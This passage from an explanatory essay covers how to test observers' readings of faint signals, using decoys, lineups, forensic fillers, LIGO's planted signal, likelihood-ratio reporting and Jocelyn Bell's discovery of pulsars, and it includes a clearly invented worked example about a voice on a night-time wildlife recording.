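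He then added an imaginary legal system. An eyewitness picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the witness and the examiner identify the suspect, and half the time if the witness does but the examiner is unsure. Each correct verdict earns 1 point, acquitting a guilty person loses 1 point, and convicting an innocent one loses 10.

| Threshold for a match | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Score per 100 suspects, 10 guilty | Score per 100 suspects, 90 guilty |
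|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 62.4% | 1.6% | 77 | 31 |
| 2.5 | 69.6% | 3.5% | 59 | 41 |
| 2.0 | 74.4% | 6.3% | 33 | 47 |

A lower threshold always puts innocent people at greater risk, but the total score can still improve when most suspects are guilty. This is the best argument for giving examiners contextual information. Thompson objects that examiners learn about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose accounts may be incomplete or slanted. Weighing all the evidence is also the court's job, and jurors may count the same evidence twice if it has already influenced the examiner.

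The size of the increase in wrongful convictions depends heavily on how the model treats uncertain results. Thompson lowered the threshold for ruling a suspect out along with the threshold for a match, so many innocent people who would have been excluded got an inconclusive result instead, and the court convicted half of those the witness had picked out. If only the threshold for a match fell from 3.0 to 2.0, wrongful convictions would rise from 1.6% to about 1.9%. If courts never convicted on an inconclusive result, the rate would rise from 0.04% to about 0.7%. Wrongful convictions rise in every version, but the increase ranges from a fifth to seventeenfold.

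Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, treat the model as proof that lower thresholds can markedly increase the risk to innocent people. The model proves this for the imaginary system, but Thompson says his figures are not estimates of real error rates.

### Does the order reduce errors?

Two experiments tested whether the order in which people receive information protects their final judgements, and neither found that it did. Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, recruited 252 people involved in investigating deaths. They all received the same autopsy photographs of four people who had each died from a single gunshot. Some also received a story and scene photographs that suggested suicide, and others received material that suggested homicide. They gave an opinion after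 each set of information, although more than a third did not answer in each case. The table combines the four cases.

| Order | Context suggested | Final opinions | Agreed with the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopsy, then context | Suicide | 138 | 94 (68%) |
| Autopsy, then context | Homicide | 124 | 99 (80%) |
| Context, then autopsy | Suicide | 132 | 59 (45%) |
| Context, then autopsy | Homicide | 140 | 82 (59%) |

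Participants who saw the autopsy first, as linear sequential unmasking recommends, agreed with the context more often (74%) than those who saw the context first (52%). They seem to have given the most weight to whatever they saw last. The context didn't necessarily mislead them, because deciding whether a death was suicide often requires knowing the circumstances. The first opinions were still useful. Before the group in the first row read the suicide story, only 13% of its opinions were suicide, so a court could see from a written record of both opinions how little of the conclusion came from the body.

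Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, most of whom had no experience of assessing criminals. Participants used a checklist to estimate the risk that a fictional offender would commit another crime, then decided how closely to follow its result. Some read only the facts they needed for the checklist, while others also read irrelevant details before or after using it. The irrelevant details made people depart further from the checklist's result, and the data were about 23 times as probable if this bias existed as if it didn't. Delaying the details did not help, and the data were about 6 times as probable if the delay had no benefit as if it did.

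Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride objected that the expanded procedure would exclude irrelevant details altogether. In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere answered that psychologists who assess offenders often can't avoid such details. The critics' other objection matters more for people who read sensor records. Before participants made their final decision, the researchers told all of them the correct checklist score. This erased any errors in the first reading, which is the stage that unmasking is mainly supposed to protect.

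Neither experiment compared examiners' errors with and without unmasking on records with known answers. For fingerprints, such a trial would need to be very large because false identifications are rare. Suppose unmasking cut them from 0.35% to 0.15%, a difference that a modest shift in criterion could produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a trial would need about 10,000 non-matching pairs in each condition, almost five times as many as Ulery and colleagues' examiners judged in their first round of tests. Using deliberately difficult pairs would produce more errors and allow a smaller trial, but the results might not apply to ordinary cases.

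## How can a reading be tested against records whose content is known?

Hiding the expected answer may reduce an observer's errors, but it does not show how many remain. To find out, a tester has to give the observer some records whose content the tester knows, without saying which ones they are. The tester can then count false alarms in the empty records and misses in the records with a planted signal.

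### Blank trials and decoys

A blank trial replaces a real record with an empty one, and a decoy is an empty record mixed in with real ones. Robert Wood ran a blank trial when he secretly removed the prism from Blondlot's N-ray apparatus. One such trial can expose a large illusion, but measuring an error rate requires many trials.

Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle?*, reanalysed an experiment in which 59 people looked at sets of four coloured maps. In half of the trials, one map came from a different statistical model. In the other half, the blank trials, all four maps came from the same model. Participants could pick the odd one out or say that they saw no difference.

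One participant picked a map in 36 of the 48 trials with a real difference (a 75% hit rate) and in 15 of the 48 blank trials (a 31% false-alarm rate), which gives d′ = 1.16 and c = −0.09. Measuring the false-alarm rate required the blank trials. Two other participants were about equally sensitive with most colour schemes, but one was much readier to report a difference. The analysis counted any pick in a trial with a real difference as a hit, so some hits may have been picks of the wrong map.

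Decoys can also show how far to trust an observer's reports on real records. Suppose a sonar analyst flags 15% of real images and 10% of decoys. If wrecks are rare, about 10 of every 15 flags on real images are false.

A small number of decoys says little about rare errors. An analyst who flags none of 100 decoys could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%, since

0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8%

and at that rate a search of 10,000 empty images would produce 300 false alarms. Fingerprint examiners who wrongly identify 0.15% of non-matching pairs would need about 670 such pairs to make one error on average. The measured rate also depends on what observers expect. If they know that half of the records are blank, their false-alarm rate may not apply to a search in which nearly all are.

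### The lineup protocol

Decoys usually measure an observer's error rate, but they can also test a single record. In 2009 the statistician Andreas Buja and his colleagues proposed the lineup protocol, which works like a police lineup:

1. The researcher decides what the record would look like with no signal, and simulates 19 plots of that kind.
2. The researcher puts the real plot in a random position among them.
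3. Someone who has not seen the real plot picks the panel that looks most different.

If the real record contains no signal, the viewer has a 1/20 chance of picking it. For five independent viewers, the probability that two or more pick it is

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 2.3%

*Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) describes methods that hide the real panel among decoys as a compromise between curiosity and scepticism, because people can look for any pattern while the decoys show what chance produces. The method fails if something other than the data reveals the real panel. For this reason, *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) criticises charts that show real and simulated data side by side in different colours.

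Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013) found in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* that lineups performed about as well as standard statistical tests. Lineups did better when contaminated data violated the tests' assumptions.

Li, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, found a larger gap between statistical tests and human viewers. They collected 7,974 judgements of 1,152 lineups from 443 people. The plots showed residuals, the differences between the data and a model's predictions. A good model leaves residuals with no pattern, but the researchers had built a curve or an uneven spread into the real panels. In the main comparison, the appropriate test detected the curve in 69% of lineups and the viewers detected it in 32%. For the uneven spread, the figures were 76% and 56%.

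Li and colleagues see the viewers' lower sensitivity as an advantage, because the statistical tests also flagged defects too small to matter. But lower sensitivity also makes faint signals easier to miss. A lineup is more useful when no suitable test exists or when nobody knows in advance what kind of pattern to look for.

### When viewers see the same panels

The 2.3% figure is too low if all five viewers look at the same 20 panels, because one panel may look odd to all of them by chance. Vanderplas and Hofmann (2019), in *Statistical Lineups for Bayesians*, showed 14 people a lineup that contained only noise, and 11 of them chose the same panel. If each person had chosen independently and at random, that much agreement would occur about once in 32 billion lineups.

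Their correction uses a number α, which is small when a few panels attract most of the choices. If one viewer has picked a certain panel from a lineup of m, the probability that the next viewer picks it too is

(α + 1)/(mα + 1)

If α is very large, the probability that two viewers pick the same panel is close to 1/m, as if they chose independently. If α is zero, everyone picks the same panel. Most earlier studies fit a value between 0.05 and 0.1. With α = 0.07 and 20 panels, the probability is 1.07/2.4, or 45%, instead of 5%. The table shows how often viewers would pick the real panel if it contained no signal.

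| Viewers out of five who pick the real panel | Independent choices | Same panels, α = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| At least 2 | 2.3% | 6.5% |
| At least 3 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 0.7% |

The correction raised the p-value for one published lineup from 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.048. In another lineup, described in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014), 12 of 72 viewers picked the real plot, and the published p-value was 0.0077. With α = 0.07, the p-value would be about 0.1.

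VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues later published the method in a journal article, *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*. Researchers can estimate α by showing people lineups of pure noise, as Li and colleagues did with 36 lineups and 720 judgements. Giving each viewer fresh decoys solves only part of the problem, because the real panel could still look odd to everyone by chance. Adding panels helps even with a single viewer, who has only a 1% chance of picking the real panel out of 100 by chance.

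### Fillers in forensic comparisons

The filler-control method applies the same idea to forensic evidence. The examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with several prints, one from the suspect and the others, called fillers, from people known to be innocent, without knowing which print is the suspect's. If the examiner matches the mark to a filler, the laboratory can detect the error. In an ordinary comparison, a false match to an innocent suspect may go unnoticed for years.

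In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 347 undergraduates and then 105 forensic science students. Some participants compared each mark with one suspect's print, and others with the suspect's print and three fillers.

| | Undergraduates, suspect only | Undergraduates, with fillers | Forensic students, suspect only | Forensic students, with fillers |
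|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched a guilty suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Matched an innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of a suspect match | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Correctly said "no match" | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |

The fillers cut false matches to innocent suspects by about two thirds, and a match to the suspect became stronger evidence of guilt. But participants also matched far fewer guilty suspects and cleared fewer innocent ones by saying "no match". In many of these cases they picked a filler instead, as they did in more than half of the trials with an innocent suspect.

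Fillers increased overconfidence, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it because participants who picked a filler learned of their mistake at once. Without fillers, the undergraduates' average confidence in their matches was within one percentage point of their accuracy, and the forensic students' average confidence was about five points below their accuracy. With fillers, both groups' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 28 points, counting filler picks, which a laboratory would discard. But when undergraduates were at least 91% confident that the suspect matched, they were right 93% of the time with fillers and 75% without.

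Fillers can also help a laboratory estimate its error rate. If an innocent suspect's print looks as much like the mark as each of three fillers does, examiners should pick the suspect one third as often as they pick fillers. The undergraduates picked a filler in 60.1% of the trials with an innocent suspect, which predicts a false-match rate of 20%. The actual rate was 13.2%, so the fillers were more tempting than the innocent suspects' prints. This probably made the method seem to protect innocent suspects better than it would with equally tempting prints.

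Professionals may behave differently from students, who also could not call a comparison inconclusive. *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* reports an experiment with 43 experienced examiners. Those who used fillers made fewer correct identifications and more inconclusive judgements, and the fillers occasionally revealed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

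There is some evidence that fillers also reduce the effect of context. In *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, they did so for novices, even when only the person verifying the first result used them. Another proposal is to give the examiner a second pair of prints whose answer the laboratory knows, without saying which pair comes from the case. This would not make the real comparison harder, but according to Rath and colleagues nobody had yet tested it.

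### A planted signal in a search for gravitational waves

Planting signals in the data tests whether observers can find them. A well-known example comes from LIGO, a pair of detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, and Virgo, a detector in Italy. They look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that nobody had directly detected by 2010. The analysts had agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add fake signals to the data and keep a record of them in a sealed envelope.

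On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded a rising "chirp", the pattern expected when two very dense objects spiral into each other. According to LIGO's account, the scientists knew the signal might be fake but treated it as real. They asked telescopes to search for an afterglow, looked for faults in the instruments, and calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. Then they wrote a paper announcing the evidence and voted unanimously that it was ready.

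On 14 March 2011, gravitational-wave researchers opened an envelope and learned that a signal in their data was fake. Their colleagues had moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave, as *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) explains. With the fake signal removed, the search found nothing above the background noise.

The analysts had found the signal but misjudged its source. They thought it came from two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but the planted signal represented a black hole and a neutron star somewhere else. They got the source wrong because the people who planted the signal had used old software with an outdated model and a sign error.

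In an earlier test, researchers came closer to missing a planted signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that an automatic check for ground vibrations had rejected it. The researchers thought that they would probably have pursued it anyway and dismissed the vibrations as its cause, but they made this judgement after learning that the signal was planted.

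LIGO (2017) suggests that the possibility of a fake signal also helped against confirmation bias, because it gave every scientist a reason to doubt what they already believed. But it had drawbacks. In Nautilus, analysts who worked on the 2010 signal describe swinging between exhilaration and exhaustion for months. After LIGO recorded its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, the physicists also had to rule out an undocumented fake, a possibility that Evans (2015) examined in a set of slides.

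One success proves that a team can find a planted signal, but not that it usually does. A team that catches only half of such signals would pass a single test half of the time. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, it would have to find 29 planted signals in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The planted signals also have to be as faint as the ones that matter, and the 2010 signal was rather strong.

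### When several observers agree

Agreement between observers is good evidence only if they would not all make the same mistake. The Greenwich schoolboys who drew the same nonexistent canals had the same perceptual limits, and the examiners who wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield's print knew what their colleagues had decided. The 11 people who chose the same panel of noise had no shared theory or shared wish to find anything in particular, but they were looking at the same image.

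Suppose that each of three observers reports a wreck in 80% of images that contain one and in 20% of images that do not. One report has a likelihood ratio of 80/20 = 4. If the observers' errors are independent, three reports have a ratio of 4³ = 64. Now suppose instead that half of the false alarms come from rocks that fool everyone, so that 10% of empty images fool all three. Each observer would then make independent errors on 11% of the remaining empty images, and the ratio for three reports would be

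0.8³ / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³) = about 5

Two more observers have barely raised the ratio. It cannot exceed 10 no matter how many observers agree, because at least 10% of empty images would fool them all.

Independent checks catch many ordinary errors. In Ulery and colleagues' full study, five examiners made six false identifications, and other examiners who judged the same pairs caught all six. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute differences between examiners' conclusions partly to the images and partly to each examiner's own threshold. A second examiner applies a different threshold but can be misled by the same image.

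Observers should work separately and write down their readings before they discuss them. This removes shared context, but the observers still have the same perceptual limits. Peiris similarly considers two parallel analyses of the same cosmological data helpful but no substitute for blinding. A second record from a different kind of sensor gives more protection. At Nikumaroro, for example, a magnetometer found no metal under a shape that several people had seen as a wing.

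Decoys can be used to measure how independent two observers are. If each flags 100 of 1,000 decoys, they should flag about 10 of the same ones by chance. If they both flag the same 60, their joint false-alarm rate is 6% instead of 1%, and their agreement on a real image is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Decoys that differ from the real record

All four tests depend on decoys resembling the real record in everything except the signal, and on planted signals resembling real ones. If simulated sonar images lack the speckle that the real sonar always produces, viewers will pick out the real image even if the seabed is empty. An analyst who can recognise decoys will make few false alarms on them, which overstates the analyst's reliability.

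Adding more decoys does not help when they resemble the target much less than the suspect does. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* describes simulated police lineups in which an innocent suspect closely resembled the culprit. When the fillers resembled the culprit much less, their number made no difference. Mayfield's case had the same problem, because a computer had chosen his print from millions for its similarity to the mark. Randomly chosen decoys would have offered him little protection, and using the other 19 candidates from the same search would have been a fairer test.

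The safest decoys are real records from the same sensor, such as sonar images of nearby seabed that a camera has shown to be empty. If researchers have to simulate decoys, they can check them by hiding one real, empty record among 19 simulated ones. If viewers pick out the real record much more often than one time in 20 over many such tests, they are noticing a difference that has nothing to do with a signal.

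Even good decoys test only the distinction they were chosen to test. The shape at Nikumaroro would have stood out from 19 pictures of empty lagoon because there was something in the water. Testing whether it looked like an aircraft would have required comparing it with 19 satellite images of fallen trees.

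## How should one faint recording be read and reported?

Anyone interpreting a faint recording should decide on the method before listening, measure how often the listeners are wrong, and report how strong the evidence is instead of giving a verdict. The case below and all its figures are invented, and it follows these steps in order.

A researcher leaves a recorder in a wood from 10 p.m. to 6.20 a.m. to count owls, then splits the recording into 500 one-minute clips. An assistant plays them the next day and hears a faint voice say "come back here" in clip 212, at 1.31 a.m. Nobody had permission to be in the wood, and the researcher wants to know whether someone was there.

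### Before anyone else listens

The researcher first protects the original recording. *Best Practices for Forensic Audio*, from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), recommends working on an exact copy and comparing hash values, short codes calculated from the whole file. If the codes match, the copy is identical. The researcher also keeps the recorder, because copying the files does not preserve its clock or settings and it may be useful for making test recordings later. The log lists the recorder's model and serial number, the position of every switch, the file format, where the microphone pointed, and the weather.

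Next, the researcher writes down what will count as a voice. Two listeners who have not heard about the assistant's report must both report speech in the clip, and their transcripts must share at least two words. Without a rule written in advance, the researcher could relax the criteria after hearing the clip. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), a standard for interpreting evidence, similarly requires laboratories to document their methods and to record and justify any departure from them.

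The researcher also lists other possible causes and a way to check each one. SWGDE warns about the electrical, conversion and listening-room problems in this table.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| A fox or an owl | Compare the clip with known calls, and listen for the sound on other nights |
| Wind moving a gate or branch | See whether the sound comes and goes with the wind |
| A phone or radio interfering with the cables | Record again with the microphone disconnected |
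| Converting or compressing the file | Play the recording in its original format |
| Noise in the room where the assistant listened | Listen on good headphones in a quiet room |
| A radio in a nearby house | Ask the neighbours, and compare the clip with that night's broadcasts |

If the last explanation is right, the assistant heard a real voice but nobody was in the wood. The researcher therefore has to determine both whether the clip contains speech and where the speech came from, and listeners can help only with the first question.

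### Asking unprompted listeners

Two new listeners, Anna and Ben, each listen to all 500 clips in random order and write down any words they hear. They work separately and do not know which clip interested the assistant or what the assistant heard, because people readily hear words that someone has suggested to them.

Anna and Ben still need some context. Fraser (2022), in *A Framework for Deciding How to Create and Evaluate Transcripts*, argues that withholding all context can introduce its own biases, and that listeners should get information that is relevant and reliable but not misleading. The researcher can tell Anna and Ben which language to expect and that the recorder stood outdoors at night, then share the rest of the story after they hand in their transcripts.

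Fraser describes a 2021 study by Robbie Love and David Wright in which eight experts transcribed the same indistinct recording and produced eight substantially different versions. Identical transcripts can be suspicious, because two people rarely transcribe even clear speech in exactly the same way. Linguistics teachers treat them as a sign of copying. If Anna and Ben submitted identical transcripts of a faint murmur, the researcher should ask whether they had talked to each other.

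The assistant picked clip 212 from 500 clips because it sounded most like a voice, so Anna and Ben would be more likely to hear a voice in it than in an ordinary silent clip, even if nobody had spoken. Playing them only that clip would be quicker, but a fair comparison would need silent clips picked the same way from another night's recording.

Transcription software could serve as a third listener. Lauren Harrington told the UK Parliament in *Written evidence (POL0002)* that AI may help with better-quality recordings, such as police interviews, but will not solve all the problems of forensic audio. The researcher can give the software the same test as Anna and Ben without settling how well it works in general. Speech recognition programs also use context to predict words, so expectations affect their output too.

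### Measuring how often the listeners are right

The researcher hides 40 more clips among the 500, all from the same recorder in the same wood. In 20, a colleague speaks quietly at a distance. The other 20 come from nights when cameras on the paths showed that nobody was there.

*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* recommends roughly equal numbers of clips with and without speech, because a listener's bias toward one answer can otherwise distort the score. If 36 of the 40 clips contained speech, someone who always said yes would be 90% correct. The researcher should not tell the listeners how many clips contain speech, because they may try to match that number.

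Anna reports speech in 14 of the 20 clips that contain it and in 6 of the 20 that do not. The likelihood ratio of her "yes" is therefore

(14/20) / (6/20) = 0.7/0.3 = 2.3

A test this small gives only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 4.8, so Anna's "yes" might be almost worthless or twice as informative as it seems. With the same hit and false-alarm rates on 400 clips, the interval would narrow to between 1.9 and 2.9. Her certainty cannot replace the test, because Fraser and Kinoshita found that confidence was a poor guide to whether listeners had heard correctly.

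### How rare speech changes the answer

Earlier recordings from the wood suggest that one clip in a hundred contains speech. The prior odds are therefore 1 to 99, and Anna's "yes" changes them to

2.3 × 1/99 = 0.024

which is a probability of 2.3%. (It looks the same as the likelihood ratio of 2.3 only because the starting probability was 1%.) Clip 212 almost certainly contains no speech, although Anna is right about 70% of the time on the test clips.

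Ben has the same scores as Anna, and he also reports speech in clip 212. If his errors are independent of hers, the two likelihood ratios multiply to 5.4 and the probability rises to 5.2%. Suppose instead that Ben had heard about the voice and that, among the clips where Anna reported speech, he also reported it in 90% of those with speech and 80% of those without. His answer would then have a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.8 = 1.1 and would raise the probability from 2.3% to 2.6%.

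Most of the positive reports would be false even if the listeners did their best. Anna would raise about 150 false alarms on 500 silent clips (500 × 0.3). If five of the 500 clips contained speech, she would report about 152 clips, and only three or four of those reports would be correct. Anna and Ben would both report speech in about 47 clips, and only two or three of those would contain speech. Clip 212 is one of dozens that both listeners picked, though it seemed special when the assistant mentioned it alone.

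### What to put in the report

The report should give the likelihood ratio and let readers combine it with what they already know. Many professional bodies recommend this, including the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, according to *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*. Traditionally, examiners instead state that two samples do or do not come from the same source, which requires a judgement about the rest of the case.

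The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, provides wording for likelihood ratios based on limited data. The next table applies this wording to clip 212, assuming that each listener is as accurate as Anna and that their errors are independent.

| Listeners who report speech | Likelihood ratio | Wording for how probable the reports are if there is speech rather than none | Probability of speech, starting from 1% |
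|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | "no more probable" | 2.3% |
| 2 | 5.4 | "slightly more probable" | 5.2% |
| 3 | 13 | "more probable" | 11% |
| 6 | 160 | "much more probable" | 62% |

In the last row, six reports are "much more probable" if the clip contains speech than if it doesn't, but there is still a 38% chance that it contains none. Readers who take the phrase to mean that speech is much more probable than no speech are confusing the probability of the evidence with the probability of the conclusion.

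The first row has a different problem. A likelihood ratio of 2.3 is weak, but it is still above 1, and three reports that each count as no help have a combined ratio of 13. The researcher should therefore publish the test scores as well as the wording, so that others can combine the results. Three significant figures would suggest more precision than 40 clips can support. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends rounding ratios below 10 to one significant figure even when the data are good, so Anna's would become 2.

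The report also has to state how many clips the listeners searched, how many they flagged, what they knew beforehand and which other causes the researcher checked. The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts not to say that findings are "consistent with" one explanation when they have not considered another. A murmur consistent with a voice may also be consistent with a fox. "We found no speech" describes only the search, and the recording may not support the stronger claim that there was no speech.

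### When "cannot tell" is the right answer

Anna transcribes clip 212 as "on the track" and Ben as "that's enough". Their transcripts have no words in common, so the clip fails the rule the researcher wrote in advance. The result is "cannot tell", because both heard something but the evidence is too weak to decide what it was.

Listeners should also be able to give this answer for individual clips. Suppose that Anna takes the same test again with a third option.

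| Anna's answer | 20 clips with speech | 20 clips without speech | Likelihood ratio of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Cannot tell | 7 | 8 | 0.9 |
| No speech | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |

Her "yes" now has a likelihood ratio of 5 instead of 2.3, and she would raise about 50 false alarms in 500 silent clips instead of 150. But she detects only 50% of the clips with speech, down from 70%.

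Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, argue that an inconclusive answer is neither correct nor wrong because it makes no claim about the source. They recommend publishing all six numbers, as in the table above. A US presidential advisory council had suggested leaving inconclusive answers out of error rates. Doing that here would raise Anna's apparent hit rate from 50% to 10 out of 13, or 77%, and hide how often she answered "inconclusive".

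Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019), in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?*, show when "cannot tell" is the best decision. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and "cannot tell" some value α in between. If the probability of speech is P, the expected values are

"speech": P

"no speech": 1 − P

"cannot tell": α

so "cannot tell" is best when α is larger than both P and 1 − P. If α is 0.95, this means any probability between 5% and 95%. Clip 212, at 5.2%, is only just inside that range. With Anna's report alone, at 2.3%, the best answer would be "no speech".

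This calculation suits the person who has to decide what happened, because P depends on the prior odds as well as on the recording. It also treats a missed voice and an imagined one as equally bad. A search party looking for a lost child should choose different values, because for them missing a voice is worse than imagining one.

### The cost of too much caution

Swofford and colleagues point out that a listener who always says "cannot tell" never makes an error but is also no help. According to *How to make better forensic decisions*, allowing that answer also gives examiners two criteria instead of one, and they can leave every case between the two unanswered. Test results then contain little information about the hard cases. One solution is to ask Anna for a probability for every clip in the test, even those she would call "cannot tell" in a report.

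Requiring more listeners to agree also makes it easier to miss real speech. The next table assumes that five of the 500 clips contain speech and that the researcher keeps a clip only if every listener reports speech in it.

| Listeners who must all agree | Clips with speech kept, out of 5 | Silent clips kept, out of 495 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 149 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 45 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 13 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

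Requiring six listeners to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but also loses about 88% of the real voices. It is better to keep the 47 or so clips that both listeners flagged, without announcing any of them, and gather a different kind of evidence, such as camera footage from the same minutes.

### Jocelyn Bell's "scruff"

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed a faint irregular patch on the paper charts from a new radio telescope. The patch, which she called "scruff", looked neither like the flickering sources she was studying nor quite like interference from Earth. It came from the first known pulsar, a spinning neutron star that sends out regular pulses of radio waves.

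Bell noticed the signal in a way that can also produce false alarms, so what she did next mattered. The telescope produced 96 feet of chart paper a day, and she analysed it all by eye. Bell Burnell (1979) later explained in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* that her group had decided not to computerise the work at first, partly because it is easier for a person to recognise an unfamiliar kind of signal than to program a computer to do so.

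She first repeated the observation with a faster recorder, which would show more detail. For weeks she recorded only noise and accepted it as noise, whereas Barnes, in the Davis–Barnes experiment, had found his expected peak even when the voltage was wrong. The scruff returned in late November, and the faster chart showed pulses 1⅓ seconds apart. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, thought at first that they must be man-made. He came to the observatory the next day to watch, and the pulses appeared again.

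Bell could tell when to look because the scruff kept sidereal time, which is time measured by the stars. A star returns to the same position in the sky about 3 minutes and 56 seconds earlier each day. According to the timeline in Penny (2013), *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars*, Bell first noted the scruff on 6 August and saw the pulses on about 28 November, 114 days later. In that time a star's daily appearance moves by

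114 × 3.93 minutes = 448 minutes

or about seven and a half hours. A machine that someone switched on at the same time every night would not have moved with it.

The prediction was also narrow. A source took about four minutes to cross the telescope's beam, so interference that struck at random times would have only about a 1 in 360 chance of falling in the right window on a given day. The first repeat Bell noticed could have been a coincidence she had picked out from miles of chart, but later appearances at the same sidereal time tested the prediction.

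Then the group checked for sources on Earth and faults in the equipment. Other astronomers work by sidereal time, so Hewish asked nearby observatories whether they were transmitting. The group ruled out radar reflected from the moon, satellites in unusual orbits and a large metal building beside the telescope. Two colleagues detected the pulses with another telescope that had its own receivers. Another colleague, John Pilkington, measured how the pulses spread out by frequency, which showed that the source was far outside the solar system.

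This left the possibility that the signal came from another civilisation, which the group jokingly called "little green men". Hewish reasoned that such a transmitter would probably be on a planet, so its motion around a star should make the pulses arrive alternately closer together and further apart. His measurements showed only the effect of the Earth's motion around the sun, which a transmitter on Earth would not have produced. Just before Christmas, Bell found scruff in a different part of the sky, checked old charts and saw it there too. A few hours later, at the observatory, she got the cold-weakened equipment to work for the five minutes she needed and recorded pulses 1.2 seconds apart. Two civilisations were unlikely to be signalling to Earth on the same frequency at the same time.

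Bell Burnell found two more sources in January 1968, then searched all her earlier charts. She found several faint candidates but did not count them as discoveries, because none was as definite as the first four. The group published in February, about three months after the first clear pulses, based on only three hours of observation of the first source. Some people thought the group had kept the discovery secret for too long, but Bell Burnell disagreed.

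The group could easily have been too cautious. Most odd marks on such charts were interference, and after weeks of empty recordings Bell had good reason to stop. Hewish recalled that Martin Ryle, who led the observatory, half-jokingly suggested burning the records in case people tried to contact the aliens and provoked an invasion.

People remember the scruff because it was real, so the story does not show how often such marks deserve weeks of work. Repeating an observation does not make it true, either. Deep Sea Vision also went back for a better look at its supposed aircraft and found a rock formation. In both cases, the second observation could have supported or contradicted the first interpretation.

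The researcher in the wood can do the same with clip 212. Running two recorders in different places for several more nights would show whether the sound returns and roughly which direction it comes from. If it comes from a neighbour's radio, it should match the broadcast schedule, and if it comes from a gate, it should recur on windy nights.
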